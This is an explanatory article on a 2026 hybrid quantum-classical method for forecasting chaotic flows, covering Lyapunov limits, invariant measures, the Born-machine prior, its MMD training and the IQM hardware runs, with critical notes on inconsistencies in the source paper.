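# How the 2026 UCL hybrid quantum-classical model for chaotic flows works

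## What problem does the model address, and what are its parts?

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a method for forecasting chaotic flows, such as turbulent flow in a channel. An ordinary neural network makes the forecasts. During training, a penalty discourages predictions whose statistics depart from a reference distribution, which a small quantum circuit supplies. Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney of University College London's Centre for Computational Science presented the method in *Quantum-informed machine learning for predicting spatiotemporal chaos with practical quantum advantage*, published in Science Advances on 17 April 2026. They claim a practical quantum advantage for the method, meaning a useful gain that they attribute to the circuit.

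Forecasting doesn't use a quantum computer. The quantum circuit runs only before the network's training begins, and its output is stored as a set of probabilities that are used only during training.

### Two ways a forecast fails

A system is chaotic when small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The system can still be deterministic, meaning the same starting state always leads to the same future, but nobody knows the starting state exactly. The Lyapunov time, τ, is the time over which a small error in that state grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so an initial error δ becomes δ·e^(t/τ) after a time t.

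If the starting state is wrong by one part in a million, the error grows to about 150 parts in a million after five Lyapunov times and about 2 percent after ten. After 13.8 Lyapunov times (the natural logarithm of a million), the error is as large as the quantity itself, and the forecast is no more accurate than a typical state of the flow picked at random. The formula stops applying around there, because the error cannot exceed the range of the system.

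Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 6.9 Lyapunov times, or 2.3 for each extra correct digit. A learned forecaster whose error is already 1 percent has 4.6 Lyapunov times in all. That fits the rule of thumb in *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), a paper on learning chaotic dynamics, that no prediction stays aligned with the true trajectory beyond a few Lyapunov times. Training cannot remove this limit, which would apply even to a forecaster with a perfect copy of the flow's equations.

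The other failure comes from how learned forecasters make long predictions. The network takes in one frame, a snapshot of the flow on a grid, and returns the next. A longer forecast, called a rollout, repeats this step, using each output as the next input. In ordinary next-frame training, all the inputs are true frames, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, they are the network's own slightly wrong outputs. The training data may have included nothing like them, so the next output can be a little worse, and the rollout can drift into states that the real flow never reaches.

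A system with a single variable can show one of the two failures without the other. The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Small errors double at each step on average, which makes the Lyapunov time about 1.44 steps. If one sequence starts at 0.2 and another at 0.200001, then after 20 steps, or roughly 14 Lyapunov times, the first is at 0.82 and the second at 0.03. The exact forecast is lost, but both sequences follow the correct rule and continue to behave as the map should.

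Suppose a learned forecaster has the rule slightly wrong and uses 3.83 in place of 4. Its error over a single step never exceeds 0.043, which might look respectable on a test of next-step accuracy. But its rollout ends up cycling forever through three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, while the true map keeps moving over the whole interval. Correcting this requires a more accurate rule, not a more accurate starting value.

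Learned models of larger systems fail in the same way. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) includes tests on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional example of chaos and one of the three systems Wang and colleagues used to test QIML. Models with a large systematic error per step settled into states outside the true attractor, the set of states the system keeps visiting in the long run. Models with a small systematic error stayed near the attractor and kept the right statistics.

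A small average error over one step is also not enough by itself. *CasEm* (2026), a paper on long forecasts with neural networks, notes that weather models that forecast well over short periods may still not simulate the climate stably or accurately. Accumulated errors can distort the statistics, break physical constraints or make the computed values grow without limit.

Wang told Roger Highfield, in the Science Museum blog article *From Turbulence to Treatments*, that in forecasting severe weather or designing aircraft, "you cannot afford an AI that drifts away from reality". According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), a rollout on any sufficiently hard problem will eventually diverge from the truth, whatever the training, but quite long and stable rollouts are achievable for flows whose statistics stay constant over time. QIML addresses these flows,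 since a fixed reference distribution makes sense only if the flow's statistics don't change.

### The invariant measure

A long forecast of a chaotic system can correctly predict how often each kind of state occurs, even if it can't predict the exact state. The system's invariant measure is the distribution that gives these frequencies.

Mathematicians know this distribution exactly for the logistic map. Its density at x is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is high near both ends of the interval and low in the middle. Over a long run, the sequence spends 20.5 percent of its steps between 0 and 0.1 and only 6.4 percent between 0.45 and 0.55. Nearly every starting value, including 0.2 and 0.200001, gives the same percentages. Under the faulty rule with 3.83, the sequence eventually spends a third of its steps at each of three points.

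A distribution is invariant if it stays the same when the rule moves every value in it forward one step. Write T for one step of the system, A for any set of states, and T⁻¹(A) for the states that land in A on the next step. A measure μ is invariant if μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every such set. In the logistic map, a number lands between 0 and 0.1 exactly when its predecessor lay within 0.0257 of either end. The two intervals at the ends each account for 10.2 percent of the visits, and together they match the 20.5 percent between 0 and 0.1, apart from rounding.

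Ergodicity makes the invariant measure usable in practice. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) explains that in an ergodic system, time averages along a single typical trajectory converge to averages under this measure. One long simulation is therefore enough to estimate the flow's statistics, and its exact starting point hardly matters. The paper's goal is a forecaster that preserves these statistics without trying to match trajectories over the long term.

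A learned model generally has its own invariant measure, which may differ from that of the true system. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), the researchers took 5,000 points on the true attractor and moved them forward with both the true equations and a learned model. The distance between the two clouds of points eventually levelled off, because the learned model had settled onto its own measure. When the training data were noisier, a conventionally trained model settled onto a measure further from the true one.

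*Physics is the Best Teacher* tests models on their statistics. Each model runs from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, far longer than it could be expected to follow the true path. The evaluation discards the first five Lyapunov times and compares the remaining 450,000 states with an equally large set from an accurate solver. The system in that test has only three variables. A frame in the QIML tests has 512 or 4,096, too many to tabulate the full distribution. Wang and colleagues instead compare summaries of it, such as the histogram of velocities and the energy spectrum, which describes how the kinetic energy divides among structures of different sizes. Agreement on a few summaries is weaker evidence than agreement on the whole distribution, since two quite different flows can share a velocity histogram.

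QIML is trained with both a statistical penalty and an ordinary next-frame error, because a forecast must match the flow's statistics and also get the step from one frame to the next right. Randomly shuffling the frames of a real flow would leave every single-frame statistic unchanged, but the result would be useless as a forecast.

Wang and colleagues give two conflicting Lyapunov times for the two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, one of their three flows, so it is unclear how far their 1,000-step rollouts go beyond the limit of exact prediction. The main text gives 500 steps, so a rollout covers about two Lyapunov times. A figure caption equates step 20 with 0.20 Lyapunov times, which implies a Lyapunov time of 100 steps and a rollout of ten Lyapunov times. A starting error grows only about sevenfold over two Lyapunov times, so a very good forecaster might still follow the true flow, but the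 error grows 22,000-fold over ten. Wang and colleagues judge these long forecasts on statistics because they do not expect exact prediction beyond about one Lyapunov time, and that reasoning is much more compelling if the caption is right.

### Qubits, shots and the Born rule

The reference distribution in QIML comes from a quantum circuit. Understanding how a circuit can represent a distribution requires only a little quantum mechanics.

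An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit always gives 0 or 1. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and the two probabilities add up to one.

A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of bits. Ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 amplitudes, one for each string from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and fifteen qubits have 32,768. The Born rule turns these amplitudes into a probability for each string, so the qubits' state defines a distribution over the strings. The circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, that prepares the state. Many of the gates have an adjustable angle, and changing the angles changes the distribution. A Born machine is a circuit whose measured strings serve as samples from a learned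 distribution.

Without entanglement, the ten qubits would give independent bits, and ten numbers would fix all 1,024 probabilities. Gates that act on pairs of qubits remove this restriction by entangling them. For example, two entangled qubits can share a state whose only possible results are 00 and 11, each with probability one half, so each bit is random but the two always match.

The amplitudes can't be read directly. Running and measuring the circuit once, called a shot, returns a single string of ten bits and destroys the superposition, so the state has to be prepared again for the next shot. The distribution has to be estimated by counting how often each string appears over many shots. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 shots in each round of training, at which a string with probability 1/1,024 appears about 20 times, give or take four or five. With fifteen qubits, the same number of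 shots is less than one per possible string, so the count for any single string is a poor estimate of its probability.

An ordinary computer can also do the arithmetic at this size, because a list of 1,024 amplitudes, or even 32,768, takes up very little memory. A program called an emulator can calculate what an ideal, noise-free circuit would do. Wang and colleagues used both emulators and a real quantum processor.

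### The three stages

The data come from a conventional numerical solver, which simulates each flow on an ordinary computer and produces a long series of frames. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation gives frames of 512 points along a line. Kolmogorov flow, a fluid in a periodic two-dimensional box under a wave-shaped force, gives frames of 64 × 64 points. For the third system, the team simulated turbulence in a three-dimensional channel and kept a two-dimensional slice, also reduced to 64 × 64 points. Fluid passes in and out of this slice, so no self-contained equation governs the flow within it. For each system, 80 percent of the data went to training, 10 percent to validation and 10 percent to the final tests.

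The next part is the circuit, which has 10 or 15 qubits and at most about 300 adjustable angles. It always starts with every qubit at 0 and takes no flow data as input. An optimiser running on an ordinary computer compares samples from the circuit with samples from the simulated flow and adjusts the angles until the two sets resemble each other. The trained circuit's output distribution, called the Q-Prior, summarises the flow's velocities. Only this stage can use a quantum computer.

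In the last stage, the team trains the forecaster, a Koopman network. The network encodes a frame as a list of numbers, advances that list with a matrix and decodes the result into the next frame. Training reduces both the error in the predicted frame and the gap between the statistics of the predictions and the Q-Prior, which stays fixed. The trained network then makes its rollouts without the Q-Prior.

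The network uses the Q-Prior only during training, so the Q-Prior can affect forecasts only through the weights learned then. It contains frequencies from simulated data and no law of motion or conservation law. Highfield calls it a "physics cheat sheet" that the AI uses to make predictions and says the method makes the AI obey the laws of nature, but both descriptions need some care for these reasons. Without the Q-Prior terms, the model is a plain Koopman network with the same architecture, which Wang and colleagues use as the baseline for their main comparisons.

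## What does the quantum circuit learn about the flow?

The trained circuit assigns a probability to every string of ten or fifteen bits. How much it has learned about the flow depends on what each string represents. The fullest account of the method is the preprint of the Science Advances paper, which first appeared as Wang, Xue and Coveney's *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems* (2025). It describes a string as a place in the frame in some passages and as a range of velocities in others. These descriptions are incompatible, and most of the evidence favours velocities. If a string does represent a range of velocities, the circuit learns how common each range is but nothing about where in the flow those velocities occur.

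### From zeros to a distribution

Every qubit starts at 0. The circuit then applies three to eight layers of gates. Each layer rotates every qubit about the y, z and x axes, and each rotation has its own adjustable angle. Controlled-Z gates, which have no adjustable angle, then act on pairs of neighbouring qubits. After the last layer, measuring the qubits produces a string of bits.

A y-rotation by an angle θ gives a qubit that started at 0 the amplitudes cos(θ/2) for 0 and sin(θ/2) for 1. The chance of measuring 1 is therefore sin²(θ/2), which is one half at 90 degrees. Amplitudes can also be negative or complex, and their sign or complex angle is called the phase. A z-rotation changes only the phase. This does not affect an immediate measurement, because the Born rule uses only the squared magnitude, but it affects how amplitudes add or cancel in a later rotation.

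The controlled-Z gate also works through phases. It reverses the sign of the amplitude of every string in which both of its qubits are 1. Suppose two qubits each undergo a 90-degree y-rotation, so that the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 all have amplitude 1/2. The gate changes the last amplitude to −1/2, and all four probabilities are still 1/4. But a further 90-degree y-rotation of the second qubit makes the amplitudes of 00 and 11 cancel. Only 01 and 10 remain, each with probability 1/2, so the two bits are random but always opposite. Without the controlled-Z gate, the same rotations would leave the second bit at 1 whatever the first bit was.

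So the correlations come from alternating the two kinds of gate. A controlled-Z gate immediately before the measurement has no effect, which means that a four-layer circuit has only three working rounds of them. (The formula in the preprint's supplement, read strictly, puts these gates at the start of each layer. The opening round then acts on a row of zeros and does nothing, so the count is the same.)

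If U(θ) stands for the whole sequence of gates, the probability of a string x is

p_θ(x) = |⟨x|U(θ)|0…0⟩|²

where the expression between the bars is the amplitude of x after the circuit has acted on the zeros. This is the complete definition of the Born machine, and no flow variable appears in it. The flow data influence only the choice of angles. The design avoids a common difficulty in quantum machine learning, which is that loading a large ordinary dataset into a quantum state can cost more than the quantum computer saves.

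### Counting the angles

With three rotations per qubit in each layer, a circuit of n qubits and L layers has 3nL angles. This formula matches the published counts for the ten-qubit circuits but not for the fifteen-qubit circuit.

| Flow | Qubits | Layers | Published angles | 3 × qubits × layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 10 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Kolmogorov | 10 | 6 | 180 | 180 |
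| Channel, quantum processor | 10 | 8 (implied by the count) | 240 | 240 |
| Channel, emulator | 15 | 6 | 240 or 300 | 270 |

Wang and colleagues give 240 angles for the fifteen-qubit circuit in the journal's main text, but the preprint's supplement has 240 in one place and about 300 in another. Three rotations per qubit would make 45 angles per layer, and neither total is a multiple of 45. With two rotations per qubit, 240 angles would need eight layers and 300 would need ten. Wang and colleagues mention "2–3 rotation gates per layer" in one passage, but that doesn't agree with the six layers they report for this circuit. In the preprint's Methods section, they describe a circuit with x-rotations only. At one angle per qubit, the 240 angles on the quantum processor would need 24 layers, three times the stated maximum.

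These discrepancies are small, and on any reading a single circuit has a few hundred angles at most. There is a larger discrepancy in the number of circuits. In the main text, the team trains one Q-Prior per flow, once. In the storage calculations, they count 1,200 circuits for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, one for each simulated trajectory, and 595 for the channel, one for each snapshot. For Kolmogorov flow they count 320, again one per snapshot, but for only one of the 40 trajectories. In total, the channel's circuits would have 142,800 angles (240 each) and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky circuits would have 144,000 (120 each).

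The public code's README suggests how the two descriptions fit together. It lists a folder of aggregation scripts, and the network's training script loads a single stored Q-Prior for each flow. Wang and colleagues probably merged the outputs of many circuits into one distribution, at least for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, for which the README includes a post-processing command that takes the number of trajectories as input.

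### Does a string stand for a place or a velocity?

In the preprint's Methods section, each string corresponds to one location on the simulation grid. The circuit should produce that location with a probability proportional to the speed there:

P(r) = |u(r)| / Σ |u(r′)|

where u(r) is the velocity at location r and the sum runs over all locations. To get target samples, the team would draw locations at random with these probabilities, so that fast regions come up often and slow ones rarely.

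Elsewhere in the supplement, Wang and colleagues describe sorting the velocities into one-dimensional histograms with between 1,024 and 32,768 bins. Each string is then the number of a bin, and its probability is the share of velocities in that bin. This agrees with their description of the C-Prior, the classical substitute for the Q-Prior, as a network that takes in one velocity value at a time and learns the distribution of "local velocity magnitudes". The team trained the C-Prior on the same target quantity as the quantum circuit.

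A three-qubit example shows the difference. Three qubits have eight possible strings, which can label either the eight points of a row or eight speeds from 1 to 8. Suppose the speeds along the row are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1, rising smoothly to a peak in the middle. If strings are locations, 000 is the first point and has probability 1/16, because its speed is 1 and the speeds add up to 16. If strings are speeds, 000 means speed 1 and has probability 1/2, because four of the eight points move at that speed. The table gives both targets for this row, for the same speeds in a shuffled order, and for a row with every speed doubled.

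| Speeds along the row | Location target, in sixteenths | Histogram target for speeds 1 to 8, in eighths |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1 (shuffled) | 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2, 2 (doubled) | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2 |

Shuffling destroys the bump but leaves the histogram unchanged. Likewise, randomly scattering the pixels of a full frame of turbulence would remove every vortex and streak without changing the histogram. The location target does change after the shuffle, but not after the doubling, because dividing by the total removes the overall speed of the flow. It also doesn't record direction, because a speed has no sign.

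The grid sizes are a good reason to doubt the location account. A Kuramoto-Sivashinsky frame has 512 points, or 128 in the reduced version used for the circuits. The two-dimensional frames have 4,096 points for the forecaster, and before reduction they had 65,536 for Kolmogorov flow and 36,864 for the channel. None of these matches the circuits' 1,024 or 32,768 strings, so pairing strings with grid points one to one would require resampling the data again. That is possible, since the README says the channel circuit has its own input file, called "reduced_data". A histogram wouldn't require resampling, because its number of bins can be chosen to match the number of strings.

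After noise caused trouble on the first quantum processor they tried, the team moved to a better one and cut the histogram from 1,024 bins to 256. That reduction also makes more sense if the bins are velocity ranges than if they are places. In the README, the stored priors for the two emulated flows have "pdf" in their file names, presumably for probability density function, the smooth counterpart of a histogram. The file names are only a hint, and the README differs from the paper in places. For example, one of its commands trains the Kolmogorov circuit with fifteen qubits instead of the paper's ten.

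The strongest evidence for the histogram account comes from the team's next paper. *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier construction as the simplest member of a family, the "diagonal k = 1 member". Here k is the number of locations that the distribution describes jointly. "Diagonal" means that the distribution comes from ordinary measurements of 0s and 1s, which don't reveal the phases. In the paper's new tests on channel flow, a k = 1 prior constrains only the overall distribution (the histogram) of velocities.

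### One point and the whole flow

The histogram is a one-point distribution. If μ is the flow's invariant measure and the frame has N points, the share of velocities in bin b is

P(b) = (1/N) Σ μ(u(r) lies in bin b)

with the sum over all locations r. Each term involves the velocity at one location only. Averaging over the locations then removes any difference between them, such as slow fluid near a wall and fast fluid in the middle of the channel.

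A two-point distribution gives the probability of each pair of velocities at two locations at the same moment. It can't be worked out from the one-point distribution alone. Suppose the fluid at each of two neighbouring points is fast half the time and slow half the time. The two points might always be fast or slow together, as they would inside one large eddy. Or one might always be fast when the other is slow, or they might vary independently. The one-point distribution is the same in all three cases.

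With 256 velocity bins, a one-point distribution has 255 independent numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. A two-point distribution for one pair of locations has 65,535. The invariant measure covers the joint behaviour of all 4,096 points in a frame, and at the same resolution there are about 10^9,864 possible frames. The flow visits only a minute fraction of them, and knowing which ones means knowing most of its long-run behaviour. The one-point histogram rules out frames with the wrong mix of velocities, but it can't distinguish a correct frame from its rearrangements, nearly all of which are noise.

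Wang and colleagues write that the Q-Prior captures distributions over domains with a dimensionality above 10,000, but 32,768 bins along a velocity axis still describe one quantity. Using more bins only describes that quantity more finely, and possibly more finely than the data support. One channel snapshot of 192 × 192 points has only about one velocity value per bin on average.

A histogram of velocities fixes their mean square, and so the total kinetic energy they contribute, but not the energy spectrum, or how that energy is divided between large and small eddies. Shuffling the pixels of a frame, for example, leaves the histogram and the total energy unchanged but spreads the energy almost evenly over all wavelengths. A one-point histogram therefore contains no information about length. In the journal abstract, Wang and colleagues credit the Q-Prior with guiding the representation of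 small-scale interactions, but any improvement at small scales would have to arise indirectly, through how the penalty changes what the network learns from the frames.

The location target would be richer for a single snapshot, because it maps relative speed and shows where the eddies are. But an invariant measure describes long-run behavior, and over many snapshots these details average out. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system is periodic and no point along its line is special, so its average speed is the same everywhere and the long-run map is flat. A circuit can produce this flat distribution exactly with one 90-degree y-rotation per qubit. In Kolmogorov flow, the average can vary only in the direction in which the force varies, and in the channel it depends on the distance from the walls. An average map also omits how much the speed varies over time, so it cannot distinguish a steady stream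 from a strongly fluctuating one with the same mean speed.

In the later paper, Wang and colleagues ran a test similar to the shuffling test on simulated channel flow. They measured how closely the velocity directions at several points vary together, on a scale where 1 means perfect coordination. The value for groups of four points was 0.882. It fell below 0.01 when they scrambled the directions separately at each site, which leaves each site's distribution, and therefore any one-point description of the directions, unchanged.

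### What the entanglement is for

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the Q-Prior's value to entanglement. The statistics of chaotic flows involve "non-local" correlations, or relationships between distant regions, which are hard to represent compactly with ordinary generative models. Because entangled qubits are also correlated, Wang and colleagues suggest that a quantum circuit is naturally suited to representing them. They present this as a hypothesis when explaining their results, but in their discussion of memory they state as fact that the Q-Prior uses entanglement to capture such correlations.

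Under the histogram account, the ten bits are the binary digits of a single bin number, which encodes one velocity at one point. Entanglement can link these digits to one another, but those links can't represent correlations between locations because no qubit represents a second location.

A circuit of this kind still needs entanglement to produce a histogram with a hump in the middle. For example, suppose a histogram has eight bins, numbered 0 to 7, and all the velocities fall in bins 3 and 4. In binary these are 011 and 100, so the first digit is always the opposite of the other two. Three unentangled qubits cannot produce this strong correlation. With each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, they would spread the probability evenly over all eight bins. An exponentially falling histogram does not need entanglement, because it splits exactly into independent digits. The entangling gates therefore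 help to reproduce the shape of a curve, which many ordinary methods can also do.

Even the binary digits are not all correlated in the smallest circuit. Each working round of controlled-Z gates extends a qubit's influence by one neighbour on either side. If the ten qubits form a line, the three working rounds of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky circuit can correlate two qubits only when they are at most six places apart. The first digit is then exactly independent of the last three, for any choice of angles. This is probably harmless in a smooth histogram, where the finest digits look close to random anyway, but the correlations fall well short of spanning the whole system.

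The later paper contains the same point in algebraic form. With B velocity bins at each of k locations, a full table of the joint probabilities needs B^k − 1 numbers, while treating the locations as independent requires only k(B − 1). The difference is how many extra numbers are needed to describe correlations between locations. For two locations with 32 bins each, the two formulas give 1,023 and 62. For k = 1, both give B − 1, so there are no correlations between locations for entanglement to represent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the larger family as "reaching spatial correlations that the single-site case cannot resolve". They also note that unentangled qubits already cover the same set of possible strings, so a large number of strings is not a benefit in itself.

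Under the location account, the entanglement would shape a map of speeds, and linked digits would at least be parts of the address of a point in the flow. But each shot gives only one address, with no information about a second point at the same moment, so the distribution of shots contains no two-point correlations either.

The theoretical argument at the end of the preprint's supplement could support the original claim, since it does concern correlations across a whole flow, but it applies to a much larger circuit than any Wang and colleagues trained. In this argument, a string has a third meaning, encoding the complete state of the system, and the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of variables. Even with one bit per grid point, a single Kuramoto-Sivashinsky frame would take 512 qubits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument, including the lack of a rigorous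 lower bound on what classical models would need.

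## How was the circuit trained, and which parts ran on a quantum computer?

Wang and colleagues trained most of their circuits on ordinary computers. Only one of the four Q-Priors they describe, which was for channel flow, came from a quantum processor.

### The training loop

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues give the training procedure as Algorithm 2. It starts every angle at a random value between −180 and 180 degrees, then repeats five steps. Each pass through the five steps is called an epoch.

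1. Build the circuit with the current angles.
2. Run and measure it many times to get a set of strings.
3. Draw a second set of samples from the flow data.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two sets.
5. Change the angles in the direction that reduces the MMD.

If each string is the number of a velocity bin, as most of the evidence suggests, then the flow samples are bin numbers too.

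The MMD depends on a kernel k(x, y), which scores how similar two samples are. Write x and x′ for two independent samples from the flow, y and y′ for two from the circuit, and E for an average over all possible draws. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Wang and colleagues use a "characteristic" kernel, for which the MMD is zero only in that case. With N flow samples and M circuit samples, the estimate used in training is

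MMD² ≈ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / N(N − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / M(M − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / NM

The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j, because a sample is always perfectly similar to itself.

Suppose a histogram has four bins with target probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and an untrained circuit gives each bin a probability of 0.25. A common kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), gives a similarity of 1 for two samples in the same bin, 0.607 for neighbouring bins, 0.135 for bins two apart and 0.011 for bins three apart. The average similarity is 0.6530 between two target samples, 0.5127 between two circuit samples and 0.5573 between one target sample and one circuit sample. The squared MMD is therefore 0.6530 + 0.5127 − 2 × 0.5573, or about 0.051.

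The kernel also makes the MMD smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. If the flow were always in bin 1, the squared MMD would be 0.79 for a circuit that always gave bin 2 and 1.98 for one that always gave bin 4. This helps training because the MMD can fall as the circuit's output moves towards the target, even before the two overlap. The kernel's width has to suit the histogram, though. With 1,024 bins and the same kernel, a miss by 10 bins would give practically the same MMD as a miss by 500.

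### Adjusting an angle

Two qubits are enough for the four-bin case. The earlier two-qubit circuit rotates each qubit by 90 degrees about the y-axis, then applies a controlled-Z gate and a final y-rotation of the second qubit. Here, that final rotation has an adjustable angle φ. The strings 00 and 11 then each have probability (1 − sin φ)/4, and 01 and 10 each have probability (1 + sin φ)/4. The output is uniform at φ = 0, and the squared MMD is 0.142 × (0.6 − sin φ)² for any φ.

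Algorithm 2 updates the angles by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇MMD²

where the gradient ∇MMD² gives the rate at which the squared MMD changes with each angle, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the first update moves φ from 0 to 9.7 degrees and cuts the squared MMD from 0.051 to 0.026. The second moves φ to 16.6 degrees and cuts it to 0.014. The updates converge on 36.9 degrees, where sin φ = 0.6 and the output matches the target exactly.

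An emulator can calculate the gradient directly, but on a quantum processor it has to be estimated from more measurements. For rotation gates like these, the rate at which a string's probability changes with an angle is half the difference between its probability when that angle is raised by 90 degrees and its probability when the angle is lowered by 90 degrees. Each angle therefore needs two extra batches of shots, so a circuit with 240 angles needs 480.

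Wang and colleagues value the MMD because it needs only samples, not a formula for the flow's distribution. This is less of a benefit for their histograms, which they made by sorting velocities into bins, because that gave them a table of the target probabilities before training began. In the supplement, they also mention comparing the histograms with two further penalties, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and a term for preserving peaks, but Algorithm 2 contains only the MMD.

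### Which circuits were emulated?

Wang and colleagues trained the circuits for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow entirely on an emulator. For channel flow, they trained a 15-qubit version on the emulator and a 10-qubit version on Garnet, a 20-qubit superconducting chip made by the Finnish company IQM.

The forecasts for the two simpler systems therefore did not use a quantum computer at any stage. This is easy to miss in the journal introduction, where Wang and colleagues describe the circuit in general terms as "trained once offline on quantum hardware". Their main description of the channel test also gives the qubit count of the emulated circuit.

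The researchers used the quantum hardware for only one flow because the processors need extremely low temperatures and frequent maintenance and recalibration, which makes it difficult to train on many datasets. They chose channel flow because it was the hardest of the three and the classical methods failed on it. Having two versions for the same flow allows a comparison between noisy and noise-free training, but the versions also differ in their number of qubits, so any difference between them isn't due to noise alone.

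### From Sirius to Garnet

The team first tried another IQM chip, Sirius, and training converged poorly. Wang and colleagues blame the accuracy of its gates, the limited connections between its qubits and the sensitivity of fine histograms to noise. Their specifications for the two chips include these median values:

| Property | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 16 | 20 |
| Layout | Star | Square grid |
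| Rotation gate fidelity | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Controlled-Z gate fidelity | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Relaxation time (T1) | 29.3 µs | 39.0 µs |
| Phase memory (T2, echo) | 30.2 µs | 17.0 µs |

Fidelity measures how closely a gate's result matches the ideal one. The rotation gates have the same fidelity on both chips, but the error rate for controlled-Z gates is about 2.4 times as high on Sirius (1.73 percent versus 0.71 percent).

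That difference builds up over a whole circuit. If the ten qubits form a line, eight layers contain 72 controlled-Z gates. Adding the 240 rotations gives 312 gates, close to the total of 300 that Wang and colleagues report. If each controlled-Z gate succeeds independently with a probability equal to its fidelity, all 72 would work in about 60 percent of shots on Garnet and 28 percent on Sirius.

Sirius has a star layout in which qubits interact through a shared central component, so a qubit's state has to move there and back for a two-qubit gate. One round trip has a fidelity of 98.96 percent, and linking ten qubits in a line takes at least five round trips per layer. Including these round trips lowers the estimate for Sirius to about 19 percent.

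Garnet's qubits do lose their phases sooner, but this probably mattered little for such a short circuit. *Technology and Performance Benchmarks of IQM's 20-Qubit Quantum Computer* (Abdurakhimov, Adam and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 to 40 nanoseconds as the typical duration of a controlled-Z gate. The controlled-Z gates in each layer can run in two rounds on a grid, so all eight layers of them take well under a microsecond.

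In the same benchmarks, which come from IQM itself, the median controlled-Z fidelity was 99.5 percent, slightly above Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.29 percent. Abdurakhimov and colleagues measured this with simultaneous gates well separated on the chip. When the gates were closer together, the mean fidelity fell by 0.6 percentage points. Unless the software staggers its gates, a circuit that links ten neighbouring qubits in a line uses the closer arrangement, so even 99.29 percent may be somewhat optimistic.

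IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can't Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026), a promotional article, gives a similar account of the change of chip. In it, Wang says Garnet "definitely has better fidelity" and suits this task.

### Dealing with noise

Measuring the qubits also introduces errors. Abdurakhimov and colleagues found a median readout error of about 3 percent per qubit on Garnet when reading the whole chip at once. At that rate, roughly a quarter of ten-bit strings contain at least one wrong bit. If the string is a bin number, an error in the last bit moves the sample by one bin, while an error in the first bit moves it by 512 bins, half the width of the histogram.

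Readout errors are partly predictable, so software can correct for them on average. Suppose 10 percent of a qubit's shots should give a 1, but 0s and 1s are each misread 3 percent of the time. The observed share of 1s is then 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 12.4 percent. Given the error rate, the software can recover the true share as (0.124 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.1.

For ten qubits, a full correction of this kind would involve a table of 1,024 × 1,024 error probabilities. Wang and colleagues used M3, which corrects the observed counts without inverting the whole table. M3 cannot fix errors made by the gates before the measurement.

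Cutting the histogram from 1,024 bins to 256 also reduces random sampling error. The average count per bin rises from about 20 to 78, and the typical fluctuation falls from 23 to 11 percent of the count. Ten qubits still produce 1,024 different strings, so either four strings shared each bin or two of the qubits were unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how resolution affects sensitivity to noise. They explain the reduction by saying that high-resolution distributions are sensitive to noise, but later in the same part of the supplement they write that higher-resolution distributions were more robust and that low-resolution ones tended to collapse. The README for the public code also lists the channel prior under a confusing file name, "iqm_0-9_32768", which seems to refer to ten IQM qubits but includes the number of strings for fifteen.

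Some hardware runs failed, with far too many shots giving all 0s or all 1s. Wang and colleagues discarded these runs and averaged the remaining histograms over repeated trials. They attribute the failures to temporary loss of coherence or drift in the controls, which is reasonable, but they don't say how many runs they discarded or where they set the threshold. If the strings are bin numbers, all 0s and all 1s are the two ends of the velocity range, so the threshold could affect how often the Q-Prior contains extreme velocities.

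The team tested circuits with 4 to 15 qubits and 2 to 12 layers on the IQM processors, and the errors from noise grew with both numbers. This helps explain why the hardware version has 10 qubits while the emulated version has 15.

### Choosing an optimiser

Algorithm 2 gives a simplified update rule. On the emulator, Wang and colleagues trained the circuits for the two simpler systems with Adam, which adapts the size of each angle's step using running averages of past gradients. On the hardware, they compared Adam with two other optimisers, COBYLA and L-BFGS. COBYLA needs no gradients because it fits a linear model to the losses at nearby angle settings. L-BFGS uses successive gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and chooses its steps accordingly.

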